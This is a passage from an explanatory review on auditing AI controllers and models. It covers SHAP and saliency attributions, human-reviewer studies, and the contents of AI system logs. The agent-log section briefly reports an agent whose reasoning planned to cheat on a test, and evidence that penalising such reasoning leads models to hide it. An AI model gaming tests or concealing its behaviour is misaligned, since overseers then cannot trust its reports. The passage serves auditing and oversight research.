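Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, trained a controller for the compressed-air supply of a tool factory. Two variable-speed compressors and one that is either on or off, each rated at 30 kW, feed tanks and pipes with a total volume of about 5 m³. The researchers used two weeks of operating data, recorded at five-second intervals, to set up a simulator. The controller learned entirely in this simulator by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by a numerical reward.

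At each step, the controller receives the pressure, a forecast of air demand for the next one, three or five steps, and the current level of each compressor. It outputs a setpoint for each compressor. The researchers also tested a smaller version with one compressor and a one-step forecast.

The reward is the negative sum of the energy cost, a penalty for switching the fixed-speed compressor too often, and a penalty for excess pressure:

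$$P_{\text{pressure}}=\alpha\,\max\left(0,\ \frac{p}{p_{\text{ref}}}-1\right)$$

Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the desired pressure and $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty. The formula has no penalty for low pressure, so a controller that left every compressor off would earn the highest possible reward while the factory ran out of air. The trained controller does not do this, so the simulator probably has a rule about low pressure that the paper leaves out. An auditor would need to know that rule, because machines that depend on compressed air may stop working if the factory loses pressure.

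In a simulation using one representative day of factory data, the learned controller kept the average pressure lower than the factory's existing controller did, stayed below the 8-bar limit and used about 4% less energy. The learned controller has not run the plant itself, and Bezold and colleagues leave tests over more days to future work.

### Checks that did not use SHAP

Bezold and colleagues first held the pressure at each of five values from 7.9 to 8.3 bar and gradually raised the forecast demand. At the lower pressures, the controller called for more air as the forecast rose. With three compressors, the output rose in jumps, as it would if the controller were bringing in one machine after another. Three of the five pressures were above the 8-bar limit and none was far below it, so these tests covered excess pressure better than a shortage of air.

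They also measured how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each input. They calculated this slope at 800 random states and averaged the absolute values. Pressure had the largest average in every configuration, and the forecast for the next step came second.

### Which inputs moved the compressors

For the SHAP analysis, the researchers drew 1,024 random states as reference data and another 120 to explain. They explained the sum of the compressor setpoints. The largest configuration has nine inputs and therefore 512 coalitions, few enough for an exact calculation.

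Pressure again ranked first in every configuration, and the nearest demand forecast usually ranked second. Low pressure and high forecasts raised the output. The compressor levels mattered more in the larger configurations. With three compressors and a three-step forecast, the level of compressor 1 ranked above the nearest forecast, although the forecast still ranked higher by slope.

Bezold and colleagues also explained a controller whose training they had stopped after only five rounds. Compressor level 1 ranked first, ahead of pressure. They call this ranking incorrect and conclude that attributions are meaningful only for a well-trained controller. But the scores may have described the undertrained network correctly, since such a network could well rely on an unhelpful input. The comparison is useful to an auditor because it shows that a bad controller can have a visibly different ranking,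 though it does not show that a more subtly flawed controller would.

The researchers argue that the results support using the controller in safety-critical plants, but they call for more research on rare and adversarial conditions first. The SHAP results are weaker support than they appear because of how the researchers chose which states and which output to explain.

### States the plant may never reach

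Random states can combine readings that never occur together in operation. If the researchers drew each forecast value independently, forecast demand in some states would jump from zero to full capacity and back within 15 seconds. The controller's response to such a forecast affects the scores, even if the forecast never occurs at the factory.

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, argue that a controller's response to an impossible state cannot be interpreted, so they use the conditional version of the Shapley value, based on the states the controller visits. An auditor who prefers the marginal version can take the reference data from simulated operation instead of drawing each input at random. A good controller rarely comes close to its limits, so the auditor should add runs with sudden changes in demand.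 Impossible combinations of inputs are also worth testing, but separately, as simulated sensor faults.

The network also includes an LSTM, a memory component that carries information from one step to the next, so the same readings can lead to different actions. Bezold and colleagues do not report what the memory contained when they explained isolated states. If it was empty, the scores describe a controller that has just started up.

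### Opposite effects on different compressors

Adding up the setpoints can hide an input's effect. In the following hypothetical example, a high level on compressor 1 makes the controller keep that compressor running and hold compressor 2 back.

| Input | Share for compressor 1 | Share for compressor 2 | Share of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure | +0.20 | +0.20 | +0.40 |
| Level of compressor 1 | +0.35 | −0.35 | 0 |

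The level of compressor 1 has the largest effect on each machine and none on the sum. Bezold and colleagues suggest that compressor levels scored low either because they matter little in this plant or because the controller prioritizes pressure and demand. Summing the outputs could also explain the low scores, because total output depends mainly on pressure and demand, whereas the levels help determine which machine supplies the air.

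An input's share can also understate its practical effect. If the fixed-speed compressor starts when its setpoint passes 0.5, an input that raises the setpoint from 0.48 to 0.52 gets a share of only 0.04 but switches on a 30 kW machine. An auditor should therefore explain each compressor separately, including the on/off decision as well as the setpoint.

### Consequences several steps later

The simulator raises the pressure in proportion to the surplus air. In a 5 m³ system, a surplus of 0.05 m³ per step raises the pressure by 1% per step. Starting from 7.80 bar, the pressure reaches 7.88, 7.96 and then 8.04 bar, so the plant exceeds its limit after 15 seconds. If the controller then cuts its output, SHAP will correctly attribute the cut to high pressure. This explains the corrective cut, but not the earlier actions that caused the high pressure.

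Bezold and colleagues calculated SHAP values over time, varying either demand or pressure and keeping the other inputs fixed. They describe these sequences as closed-loop, meaning that the controller's actions feed back into its inputs. But there is no such feedback if the pressure stays fixed whatever the compressors do. The plots show how the controller responds to a series of separate situations.

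Beechey and colleagues separate a controller's behaviour from its outcomes. In their example, a self-driving car follows the arrow on a road sign to the right, although the road to the left is just as long. If the car follows only the arrow and would otherwise choose at random, the arrow contributes 0.5 to the probability of turning right and 0 to the total reward. At the next junction, where a wrong turn would take the car off the map, the arrow contributes 5 to the reward.

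To attribute an outcome, an auditor can define $v(S)$ as the expected future reward if the controller has only the inputs in $S$ in one state and all its inputs in every other state. For the compressors, the auditor could replace the reward with the excess pressure over the next minute. With 100 simulated one-minute runs for each of the 512 subsets of the nine inputs, one explanation would take 51,200 runs, or about 614,000 controller steps. For larger problems, Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train neural networks to estimate these values across many states and subsets.

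Some reinforcement-learning systems include a value function, which predicts future reward. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) shows that applying SHAP to this function explains its predictions, not how the inputs affect performance through the controller's actions.

### A proposal for investigating broken limits

Bezold and colleagues explained ordinary states and chosen extremes, not failures. The following procedure is a proposal for using the same tools on failures, and they did not test it:

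1. Run the simulator on many demand patterns and save every state, including the network's memory, until there are enough broken limits to study.
2. Set aside the violations that no action could have prevented.
3. For each remaining violation, explain the controller's actions during the preceding steps, one compressor at a time.
4. Use matched safe moments as the reference data. They should have similar readings, apart from the inputs under suspicion, and no violation in the following minute.
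5. Correct the suspected input, restart the simulator from the saved state and check whether the violation still occurs. Repeat this with other inputs as a control.

Suppose the forecast predicts high demand just as the factory stops for lunch. The attribution method may assign the forecast a large positive share of the controller's actions before the pressure exceeds 8 bar. The auditor can replace the forecast with the actual demand and rerun the simulation. If this prevents 18 of 20 violations, while correcting other inputs prevents only one or two, the forecast is the likely cause in the simulator. The real plant could still differ, for example if its compressors take longer to stop.

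The second step is needed because the controller is not always at fault when a limit is broken. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) classified four of nine simulated collisions as unavoidable and five as failures of the vehicle's planner. It counted a collision as a planner failure if braking at no more than 7 m/s² would have avoided it. *WhatIf* (2026) makes a similar distinction for robots. It simulates other actions under the physical conditions inferred from the failed attempt, and if none does better, the choice of action was not to blame.

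Other methods could help choose which actions to explain. StateMask, which *RICE* (2024) describes, finds the steps at which random actions would change the final reward. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Zhang and Feng, 2025) presents a method that searches for a sequence of actions close to the original but with a better result, and tests it on simulated diabetes control and a Moon-landing game. For the compressors, such a sequence could show how early the controller had to reduce its output.

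### Why the rerun matters

Experiments with video games show the risk of relying on attribution alone. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that affect a network's output. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found 46 claims about learned game players that were based on these maps. Only three had additional or more direct experimental support.

In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the maps often highlighted the displayed score. Atrey and colleagues changed the score in four ways and let the program keep playing. Its performance fell by different amounts, but the maps stayed much the same. The correlation between the change in performance and the change in the map was at most 0.27. The maps showed that the score mattered, but they gave little indication of how badly the program would play when the score was wrong. A pressure sensor could likewise keep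 its usual attribution rank while its false readings led the controller to break a limit.

### Published studies of controller failures

The published method closest to the proposal is for robot arms. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) compare failed attempts at a task with successful ones. They extract features from the controller with a sparse autoencoder, as Xie and Al-Moubayed did with GPT-2, and name those that reliably match a concept such as "gripper near bowl". The alarm uses a linear score, which can be split exactly into a contribution from each feature.

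Suppose the gripper closes before it reaches the bowl. If the feature for closing is active and the feature for being near the bowl is inactive, the method reports that the robot decided to close too early, not that it misjudged the bowl's position. For one controller, the method detected failures with an AUC of 0.991 and produced half as many false alarms as a detector based on the controller's raw internal activity.

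Ahmed and colleagues also had to decide when a failed attempt starts to go wrong. They use the earlier of two moments. One is the last time the robot drops the object. The other is the step by which a set share of successful attempts had reached a stage that the failed one never reached. They leave the part of a failed attempt before the chosen moment out of the alarm's training, because the robot may still have been acting normally. An audit of the compressors needs a similar rule for how far back to look.

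To test the names given to the features, the researchers held individual features at a high value while the robot moved. For 12 of 14 types of movement in one controller, the share of steps in the expected direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%, which shows that the features can steer the arm. To show that a feature caused a failure, they would also have to correct the feature's value in a failed attempt and check whether the robot then succeeded. The method also does not work on every type of model.

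Li and colleagues trace failures to the training data instead of the inputs. Their controllers learned by copying expert demonstrations, and they planted faulty demonstrations in six simulated systems, including a heating system and a chemical reactor. They adapted influence functions, which the ventilator researchers had also used, to account for safety limits and for how errors grow over time. The adapted version found the planted demonstrations better than the standard one in 18 of 24 settings, tied in two and did worse in four. In the heating system with 10% faulty demonstrations, its AUC was 0.92, compared with 0.50 for the standard version. Each setting had only three repetitions, and some results varied widely.

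Part of their method weights each step by how much a small disturbance at the start of the run has grown by then. To trace a particular violation, an auditor would instead need to know how much an error at each step grows before the limit is exceeded. In a system that amplifies errors, weighting steps by that growth would give early mistakes more weight. The method would also need changes to audit the compressor controller, which learned from rewards and had no expert demonstrations to trace.

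## Whether attributions help reviewers find a model's faults

In most of the cases so far, the researchers who computed the attributions also interpreted them. An audit may instead depend on an engineer, clinician or analyst who did not build the model and does not know what is wrong with it.

Suppose the pump-fault detector relies on the time of day because the plant used to run its oldest pumps at night. An attribution can prevent harm only if its scores show this reliance and the engineer who reads them recognises it as a fault and rejects or repairs the detector. The engineer might instead assume that the time of day stands for the workload. The spacecraft tests checked only the scores. Experiments with human reviewers show that people can misread accurate scores, or read them correctly and still approve a faulty model.

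### Quality testers for a dog-breed classifier

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells image classifiers. The testers assessed a sound model and four kinds of faulty one. They saw photographs of dogs, the model's predicted breed and a map of the pixels that influenced the prediction. They then rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason.

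The maps came from Gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. All three need access to the network's gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the pixels, so the methods are not model-agnostic.

One faulty model had learned to rely on the backgrounds of the photographs. With Gradient or SmoothGrad, its median rating was 2, compared with 4 for the sound model. With Integrated Gradients, both models had a median rating of 3. Most testers said that the faulty model's maps did not highlight the part of the image they expected, but some of them still recommended the model.

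The testers rejected the other faulty models more firmly, mainly because they could see that the predicted breeds were wrong. A model trained on mislabelled images, for example, had median ratings of 1, 2 and 1. The maps would have been little help with this fault, since in a separate test on birds and dogs, the attributions for a training image looked much the same whether the model had trained on the wrong label or the correct one.

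Adebayo and colleagues acknowledged that people might rely less on a model's predictions in tasks they know nothing about. A wrong dog breed is easy to spot, but an engineer cannot tell whether a fault probability of 0.3 is wrong just by looking at it.

The tests without human reviewers also included LIME and KernelSHAP, which are model-agnostic. The researchers trained a model on birds against the sky and dogs against bamboo, then compared each method's attributions with two answer keys. On a scale where 1 means identical, LIME scored 0.59 and KernelSHAP 0.58 against a key that assigned all importance to the background. They scored 0.88 and 0.78 against a key adjusted to each method's attributions for the background without an animal. Another method, VarGrad, scored 0.08 with the first key and 0.98 with the second, so whether its attributions are judged to describe the model depends heavily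 on the key.

### Faults that reviewers do not expect

Two years later, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether reviewers need to suspect a fault before they can find it. The researchers recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, and warned a randomly chosen group about possible shortcuts. Participants rated dog-breed classifiers on a similar scale, either with one of three types of explanation or with the predictions alone.

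The first type was SmoothGrad. The second used influence functions to show the training images that had most affected a prediction. The third was TCAV, which measures how strongly an output depends on a user-chosen concept, such as stripes. The user supplies images that contain the concept, and TCAV finds the direction in the network's internal activity that distinguishes them from other images. It then measures how the output responds to a change in that direction. None of these methods is model-agnostic.

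The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the participants who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the faulty model. Those who were warned but saw no explanation still gave the model a 4.

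Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the explanations were ineffective when reviewers did not know what to look for, which is slightly stronger than the ratings support. Without a warning, reviewers gave the faulty model a median rating of 3 with any of the explanations and 4 with none, and the paper marks the results for all three methods as statistically significant. The explanations raised some doubt, but a neutral rating is unlikely to stop a company from deploying a model.

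The researchers also tested the explanations without reviewers, partly on medical images. In one task, a model estimated a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, and the planted shortcut was a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They called a model faulty if adding the shortcut switched its prediction to the associated class more than 85% of the time, and sound if this happened less than 10% of the time.

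When the clue was a tag, the maps from faulty models scored 0.65 to 0.81 for similarity to an answer key that highlighted only the tag. Scores were only 0.13 to 0.21 when the clue was a blurred background. An ordinary-looking map is therefore poor evidence that a model has no shortcut.

The maps also raised false alarms. In the dog-breed task, Gradient maps of tagged images scored 0.76 against the tag-only key for sound models and 0.71 for faulty ones. A reviewer who knew about the tag and looked at it could not have told sound models from faulty ones. They would have had to remove the tag and run the model again to find out whether it relied on the tag.

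For hand X-rays without a tag, three of the four attribution methods produced maps that differed between sound and faulty models, with a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39. The maps may therefore have contained some trace of the fault even without the tag. But a reviewer normally has no sound copy of the model to compare it with, and two sound models might also produce different maps.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may be able to reveal unknown shortcuts. It proposes a way to rate the methods, but a reviewer may miss a difference that a calculation can detect.

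### Clinicians with biased advice

In a study published in *JAMA* in December 2023, a team led by Sarah Jabbour at the University of Michigan tested explanations on people who make similar decisions at work. The 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused each patient's respiratory failure.

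Each clinician was due to assess two cases without AI, three with advice from a reasonably accurate model and three with advice from a deliberately biased one. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw explanatory heat maps marking the areas of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe one biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Its heat maps could highlight signs of age unrelated to pneumonia, such as low bone density.

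Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The table gives the change in percentage points.

| Advice | Without heat map | With heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased models, the heat maps improved accuracy by about 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The experiment therefore gives no good evidence that heat maps protect clinicians, but it can't rule out that they recover more than half of the accuracy lost.

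To detect the age bias, a clinician had to notice the highlighted bone, connect it with age and conclude that the model was using age instead of signs of disease. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that 66.7% of participants had not known that AI could be biased by patient demographics. The clinicians also had to diagnose patients rather than judge the model, and they saw only three biased cases. An auditor who compared heat maps from a hundred older and a hundred younger patients might have noticed the pattern.

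Other medical experiments suggest that explanations add little to the advice itself. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with its predictions and 88.5% with both predictions and SmoothGrad maps. The last increase was not significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

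*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a more favourable result, but its participants received only correct advice. Anything that persuades people to follow correct advice will improve their accuracy, even an explanation they have not understood, so the experiment cannot show whether explanations help people reject bad advice.

### Eight versions of the Shapley value

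The experiments with dog photographs and chest X-rays used image maps, but auditors of pumps and risk scores usually work with tables of named inputs. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues published an experiment on such tables in April 2026. Their 37 participants completed 3,735 reviews of five kinds of case, including possible card fraud, loan applications and health risks in pregnancy. Only five participants were professional fraud analysts, but 25 already knew about Shapley values.

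For each case, the participants saw a model's risk score and the underlying data. Except in the control condition, they also saw a bar chart of the four inputs with the largest Shapley values and short sentences based on them. They decided whether the case was a risk and rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation.

Each bar chart used one of the eight model-agnostic versions of the Shapley value introduced earlier. The researchers trained neural networks to estimate the scores within milliseconds. The last column of the table shows how often these networks and a slower KernelSHAP calculation ranked the same input first.

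The other columns give odds ratios. A value of 1.5 for confidence means that the odds of a higher confidence rating were 1.5 times the odds without an explanation. The odds ratios for clarity are relative to the average explanation.

| Version | Correct decision | Confidence | Clarity | Same top input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 | 90% |
| Mean baseline | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 | 83% |
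| Uniform | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 | 86% |
| Marginal | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 | 80% |
| Joint-marginal | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 | 82% |
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 | 63% |
| Counterfactual | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 | 53% |
| Filtered conditional | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 | 90% |

No version reliably improved accuracy, although the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. For the joint-marginal version, which draws each absent input separately from the data, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8 to 1.7. The explanations also did not clearly save time. The median review took about 16% longer with the zero baseline than with no explanation.

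Confidence rose most with the conditional, counterfactual and mean-baseline versions. The neural networks estimated the scores least accurately for the conditional and counterfactual versions. With only eight versions, that could be a coincidence, but it shows that explanations can increase confidence even when the wrong input is often at the top of the chart.

The researchers warn of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Higher confidence without higher accuracy is a sign of this bias but doesn't prove it. Proving it would require comparing how often participants accepted wrong scores with and without an explanation. Participants were much more likely to be wrong when the model was wrong, but they may have followed the model or simply found the same cases difficult.

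Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also checked whether standard quality metrics predicted how people would respond. One metric measures how quickly the model becomes uncertain as inputs are removed in order of importance. None of the metrics was positively associated with clarity or confidence, and participants were less confident when the attribution scores were concentrated on a few inputs. The metrics can still help debug a model, but it remains unknown whether they predict better decisions, because no version improved decisions.

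### Why reviewers miss faults

Explanations can reassure people without informing them. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* used a control that could reveal this. In ten cases, the researchers shuffled the contributions among the inputs and showed them to clinicians without saying they had been shuffled. If reviewers are as confident with shuffled contributions as with correct ones, they are not using the information in the correct ones.

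Reviewers also have to choose what to look at based on what they already suspect. As Adebayo and colleagues point out, SmoothGrad can reveal a model's reliance on a hospital tag only if the reviewer opens an image with a tag and explains the class associated with it. Influence functions also need a tagged image, and TCAV needs someone to propose the tag as a concept. If 2% of images have a tag and a reviewer opens 20 at random, there is a 67% chance that none has one.

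A long ranking creates the opposite problem, because people can invent an explanation for almost any input. Suppose an engineer can find a reason to suspect one in ten harmless inputs. A list of 20 harmless inputs would then contain at least one apparent fault 88% of the time. The engineer can explain away a real fault just as easily, for example by deciding that the time of day stands in for the pump's workload. The experiments above did not test this directly, but it is consistent with Atrey and colleagues' survey of saliency maps, in which few of the claims examined had further experimental support.

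### When reviewers did find a fault

Adebayo and colleagues cite several cases where explanations helped find a model's faults, including one where Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to show that an image classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them. Adebayo and colleagues argue that explanations have mostly succeeded when investigators already knew or suspected the fault. The chest X-ray audit fits this pattern, because DeGrave and colleagues had reasons to suspect a shortcut before they looked at the maps.

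The temporary fault in the operating-room model's anaesthesia data is an exception, since nobody had suspected it. The researchers were looking at the model's errors over several years, not at the explanation of a single prediction. They did not need to know what a correct attribution looked like, because a sudden spike in the input's share of the loss was enough to start an investigation.

Reviewers also depend less on suspecting a particular clue beforehand when they can test many possible clues automatically. For example, Janizek and colleagues found the ink marks on skin lesions by searching visual concepts, without anyone having to propose ink.

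In these investigations, the researchers set out to examine the model and could follow up on what they found. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers on the X-rays, Janizek and colleagues added ink to pictures of plain skin, and the operating-room researchers traced the spike to the hospital's record system. These published successes don't show how often a similar search finds nothing or leads to a false alarm. The studies also had no comparison group with the same data and time but no attributions.

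All the experiments with reviewers except the 2020 dog-breed study had comparison groups. But participants in all of them saw fixed predictions and explanations, and could not change an input and run the model again. A fairer test of attribution in an audit would give two groups of engineers the same faulty component, let both change inputs and rerun it, and show the attributions to only one group.

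## How AI system logs differ from operational sensor data

Engineers can rerun a component on the case that went wrong only if someone kept the inputs it received. A hospital usually has them in the patient's record. In a car or a plant, several devices keep records for different purposes, and some of these records contain the software's outputs instead of sensor measurements.

Operational sensor data are measurements of a physical system and its surroundings, usually taken at a fixed rate. An AI system log is the system's own record of its events, inputs, outputs and internal states. For example, a pump's vibration sensor might produce 1,000 readings a second throughout a shift, while the log of the pump's AI fault detector might contain a single line for that shift, with the time, an output of 0.80, a shutdown request and a software version.

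A record called a "log" may contain sensor data. Nissan and Aktar (2025), in *Detection of Anomalous Behavior in Robot Systems Based on Machine Learning*, describe their data as system logs, but they recorded the position, speed and acceleration of simulated robots at regular intervals, which is sensor data. Many real records contain both kinds of data, so an auditor has to classify each field separately.

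### Three records in one automated car

An event data recorder stores what a car did just before and during a crash. *UN Regulation No 160* (2021), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets the minimum data it must store in cars and vans. The recorder stores the speed, steering and pedal positions twice a second for the five seconds before the crash, which gives 11 values per field. During the crash, it records the change in speed 100 times a second for up to a quarter of a second.

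A recording starts when the car's speed changes by more than 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, or when an airbag, a belt tensioner or a pedestrian-protection system fires. These triggers exclude near misses, because ordinary tyres can slow a car at about 1 g, which changes its speed by only 5.3 km/h in 150 milliseconds. They also exclude many collisions with people. If an 1,800 kg car hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 40 km/h and the two move on together, the car slows by 1.6 km/h.

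The recorder's memory must hold at least three events, and new events normally replace the oldest. The recorder locks data from any crash in which a restraint or pedestrian-protection system fired, so later events can't overwrite them. The required data don't include location, date or time, and the definition of the recorder excludes sound and video.

Two of the fields were designed for a human driver. The brake field shows whether the driver pressed the pedal, and the throttle field shows how much acceleration the driver asked for. When software is driving, the brake field can read "off" during full automatic braking. An auditor who took it literally would conclude that the car had crashed without braking, even though the acceleration readings would show it slowing down.

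A data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) records whether the software or a person was driving. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025) describes two parts. The first is a list of time-stamped flags for events such as a takeover request, an emergency manoeuvre, a severe failure or a collision. The second is a series of more detailed measurements that starts when a trigger occurs. These measurements can cover incidents that an event data recorder misses, such as a collision with a cyclist. The flags help establish whether the manufacturer or the person on board was responsible, but they don't show why the driving model made a mistake.

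A list of detected objects can't include a cyclist whom the system failed to detect, so an investigator needs camera images to find the omission. An April 2026 correction to the draft UN rules, UNECE's *ADS* (2026), makes images mandatory from seven seconds before a trigger to seven seconds after it. UNECE's *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026) reports that the working group on these recorders approved definitions for detected objects in February.

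The third record is the driving model's own log. The model's developer decides most of what the log contains, which might include every detected object with a confidence score, the planned path, error messages and the software version. A model that plans ten times a second produces 50 plans in five seconds, a period for which the event data recorder keeps 11 speed readings.

| | Event data recorder | DSSAD | Driving model's own log |
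|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | Motion, pedals, restraints, status of driver assistance | Who was in control, takeover requests, failures, detail around a trigger | Detections, confidence, plans, errors, versions |
| Rate | 2 per second before the crash, 100 per second for the speed change during it | One flag per event, then a time series around a trigger | Developer's choice |
| Trigger | Sudden speed change, or a restraint or pedestrian-protection system firing | Change of control, emergency manoeuvre, failure, collision | Every step, an error or a threshold |
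| Kept | At least three events, some of them locked | For a period that the rules define | Developer's policy, subject to law |

The trigger also affects how long a recording survives. OICA and CLEPA's *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), a submission from associations of vehicle makers and suppliers, argues that sudden deceleration is too sensitive a trigger if a lorry has to keep its recordings for several months. If the memory holds three events and the lorry makes two hard stops a day, new recordings would overwrite each old one after a day and a half.

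### The log of a language-model agent

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses tools, such as a database or a web browser, receives their results and continues until it finishes the task or reaches a limit. According to *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), an agent's log can contain the prompts and instructions, the model's responses and written reasoning, its tool calls and their results, and metadata such as times and error codes.

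Suppose a maintenance agent looks up a pump's vibration history and drafts a work order. The database holds 10,000 readings, but the tool returns only the latest 100, which look normal. An auditor needs the 100 readings the agent received to explain its mistake, and all 10,000 to find out what was wrong with the pump. A log that records only "database query successful" does not help with either task.

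Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, argue that investigators need three kinds of information: the activity log, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about its tools. In one of their examples, a programming agent doesn't fix a bug because the surrounding software doesn't pass on all the error messages. Anyone who saw only the agent's answer might blame the model.

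An AI agent's log has to identify the model version, the tools, the connecting software and the system prompt, which is the standing instructions that a developer adds to each conversation. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok brought up claims of white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company attributed this to a change in the system prompt. A log with only the model's name would not have revealed that change.

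An agent's written reasoning can help investigators, but it is itself an output of the system being audited. Ezell and colleagues describe an OpenAI agent whose reasoning included a plan to cheat on a test. They also cite evidence that penalising a model for such reasoning can lead it to hide the behaviour. If developers have trained a model this way, harmless-looking reasoning is weak evidence that the model behaved well.

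### Calibration, clocks and gaps

| | Operational sensor data | AI system log |
|---|---|---|
| What a value describes | The physical system | The software's state or conclusion |
| Sampling | Usually at a fixed rate | Often one entry per event |
| Calibration | Against a known physical quantity | Against outcomes over many cases |
| Typical error | Noise and drift | The same mistake for similar inputs |
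| Time stamp | Time of measurement | Often the time of writing |
| Gap | A missing reading | Looks like a period with no events |
| Who writes it | Usually a separate device | The audited system |
| After a software update | Usually keeps its meaning | May change its meaning |

A technician can calibrate a vibration sensor by mounting it on a machine that shakes at a known rate. A single confidence score of 0.8 can't be checked this way, so the auditor has to collect many detections scored at about 0.8 and check whether roughly 80% were right. Scores that pass this check in sunshine may fail it in fog, even if the software hasn't changed.

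The event data recorder stores both sensor readings, such as speed, and system states, such as whether automatic emergency braking was active. UNECE requires the speed readings to be accurate to within 1 km/h but gives no accuracy for fields such as the braking status. A later proposal published by UNECE would require the recorder to store a reading even when the sensor can't meet the required format, and to note the limitation. The note would help an auditor decide how much weight to give the reading.

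Averaging 100 readings from a noisy sensor makes the random error ten times smaller, if the errors are independent. But averaging does little to reduce the error in a model's logged confidence scores for 100 nearly identical images, because the model will probably make the same mistake on all of them.

Matching log entries by time stamp can pair an output with the wrong input. Suppose a camera takes an image every 100 milliseconds, and the software logs each plan 160 milliseconds after the image it was based on. An auditor who matches each plan to the image nearest in time will always pick the image two frames after the correct one. The log should give each image an identifier and repeat it beside the plan based on that image.

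Gaps are easier to miss in a log than in sensor data. When a sensor normally produces ten readings a second, a missing reading is easy to spot. But if a log records only failures, an empty hour could mean that nothing failed, that the logging program crashed or that new entries replaced the old ones. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft European standard on logging, also counts an expected change that doesn't happen as an event. A system can make gaps visible by writing a short entry every second to confirm that logging still works.

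A faulty system may also produce inaccurate logs. Nissan and Aktar prefer low-level data partly because people can alter or bypass audit logs. Even without tampering, a log may show that the software sent a braking command, while the wheel speeds show that the car didn't slow down. Together, the two records suggest that the fault lies between the command and the brakes.

### Glare, confidence and an 8-metre error

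Log fields cause a particular problem when an auditor uses them as inputs to an error model. In an invented example, sunlight causes glare of 0.8 (on a scale from 0 to 1) in a car's camera. The driving software's confidence in its position falls to 0.2, and the position is wrong by 8 m. In all the available data, confidence equals 1 minus glare, and the error in metres is ten times the glare.

Two engineers each fit an error model, one using 10 × (1 − confidence) and the other using 10 × glare. Both models fit every case perfectly, including held-out test cases. Both engineers use a single record with no glare and a confidence of 1 as reference data.

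| Error model | Prediction for the reference | Prediction for the case | Share of glare | Share of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × (1 − confidence) | 0 m | 8 m | 0 m | 8 m |
| 10 × glare | 0 m | 8 m | 8 m | 0 m |

Both sets of Shapley values are correct for their models, but only the second identifies the trigger. An engineer with only the first set might try to raise the confidence score. Setting the score to 1 would leave the position wrong by 8 m, unless another part of the software uses the score. It could even make the error worse if the car relies less on the camera when confidence is low.

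The conditional Shapley value doesn't solve this. Knowing either field reveals the other, so it gives the same attributions for both error models. If the average error is 1 m, it attributes 3.5 m each to glare and confidence.

The auditor needs cases in which glare and confidence don't move together, so more data of the same kind wouldn't help. If a technician partly covers the lens in the dark, for example, confidence may fall to 0.3 without any glare. The first error model, which uses confidence, then predicts an error of 7 m, and the second, which uses glare, predicts none. If the position is wrong by 7 m, the first model predicts better, but the covered lens still triggered the error and low confidence is a symptom.

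An auditor looking for triggers should therefore leave out fields that the audited system computed after the input arrived. In the earlier driving study, the path inputs may have caused this problem if they came from the plan for the degraded images. Confidence is still useful for a warning, because the car can respond to a drop in confidence whatever the cause. An attribution method can assign a share to glare only if a device recorded a measurement of it.

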